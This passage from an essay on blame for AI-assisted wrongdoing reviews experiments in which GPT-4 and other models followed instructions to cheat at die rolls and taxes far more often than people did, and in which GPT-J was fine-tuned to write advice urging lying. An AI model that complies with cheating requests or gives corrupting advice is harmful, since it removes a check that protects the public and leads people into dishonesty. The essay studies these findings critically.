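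The bigger difference was in how often people and language models obeyed. Köbis and colleagues gave the instructions to language models and to 975 people, who earned a bonus for following them. When the instructions called for cheating as much as possible, people complied in 42% of cases and GPT-4 in 93%. In the tax experiment, people complied 26% of the time and GPT-4 61%. Companies have since replaced the models, so the exact rates are out of date. The comparison matters for blame because human refusals protect the public. A manager who asks a colleague for help with a bribe runs a considerable risk of being refused. A developer that supplies an assistant without a similar reluctance has removed this protection, whether or not it meant to.

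Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings. For the die rolls, a general reminder about fairness and integrity changed GPT-4's behaviour but left the three other models mostly compliant. The only warning that made all four mostly refuse was a flat ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions. They find this discouraging because nobody can write a separate ban for every possible wrong. But a company that sells an assistant for winning public contracts can easily foresee bribery and automatically add a ban on it to each prompt, which makes it harder for the company to plead that it had no control.

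### Advice that corrupts

In version B, the assistant influences the manager rather than the reverse. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) tested whether dishonest advice from a machine works as well as dishonest advice from a person. The researchers paid 367 people to write advice that encouraged either honesty or lying in a die-roll task, and fine-tuned GPT-J, a small open model, on that advice. Another 1,817 people then rolled a die in private and reported the number, earning from £0.50 for a one to £3 for a six. Some read no advice. The others read human or AI advice, and the researchers told half of them which it was.

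Honest reports would have averaged 3.5. People who received no advice averaged 3.98, so some were already lying. Advice to lie raised the average to 4.59 when an AI wrote it and 4.58 when a human did. Advice to be honest had no significant effect, whether it came from an AI or a human. Participants who were not told the source guessed it correctly 401 times out of 803, no better than chance. Telling participants that an AI had written the advice to lie made no difference, with reports averaging 4.61.

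Labeling an assistant as AI is therefore unlikely to protect the manager in version B from a bad suggestion. The experiment also supports giving the firm a share of the blame, since bad advice led some people to cheat who otherwise would not have. The researchers trained the model to encourage lying, so the experiment does not show how often assistants give such advice. Its results may not apply to crimes, since few people would risk a criminal conviction as readily as they would lie about a die roll.

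Leib and colleagues also asked participants to divide responsibility between themselves and their adviser, from 0 (entirely mine) to 100 (entirely the adviser's). Among those who knew the source, the average was 28 for an AI adviser and 27 for a human one. People kept most of the responsibility but assigned some to a program that, on Sparrow's view, cannot bear any. Participants could give the adviser responsibility only by taking it away from themselves. Someone might reasonably think that both parties were fully responsible, as with the two bank robbers, but the scale did not allow that answer.

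### What people's judgements can settle

Other experiments suggest that people's judgements about machines are not very reliable. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021), participants could let either another person or an algorithm perform a task that determined a third person's payment. The researchers matched the algorithm's performance to that of the people in the room, so the delegates differed only in whether they were human. The results suggest that people can free themselves of guilt more easily by delegating to a machine. If both delegates were equally good, it is hard to see why someone should deserve less blame for delegating to the machine.

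In *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021), mixed groups of people and artificial agents had to contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. Among 15 human players whose groups failed, 80% believed the humans had contributed more, although the agents had contributed very slightly more. The sample is tiny, but the result shows how people can blame a machine because they have the facts wrong.

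Surveys also leave unclear what people mean by "responsible". Some participants in *The Siren Song of LLMs* who held a manipulative chatbot itself responsible may have thought it deserved blame. Others may have meant only that it caused the harm, as one might say the brakes were responsible for a crash.

Even a large and careful survey could not establish who deserves blame. British participants blamed Robin more for using AI to write disinformation than for writing the same disinformation unaided. Perhaps they were prejudiced against the technology, or perhaps they thought, sensibly, that people who publish text they did not write should check it more carefully. Whether that is a good reason is a moral question that can't be answered by counting how many people accept it.

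The experiments can also affect blame by changing what companies ought to know. In 2020, a firm could have said it didn't know a profit dial would encourage customers to cheat. A firm that offers one now without a safeguard is ignoring a risk that researchers have measured and published.
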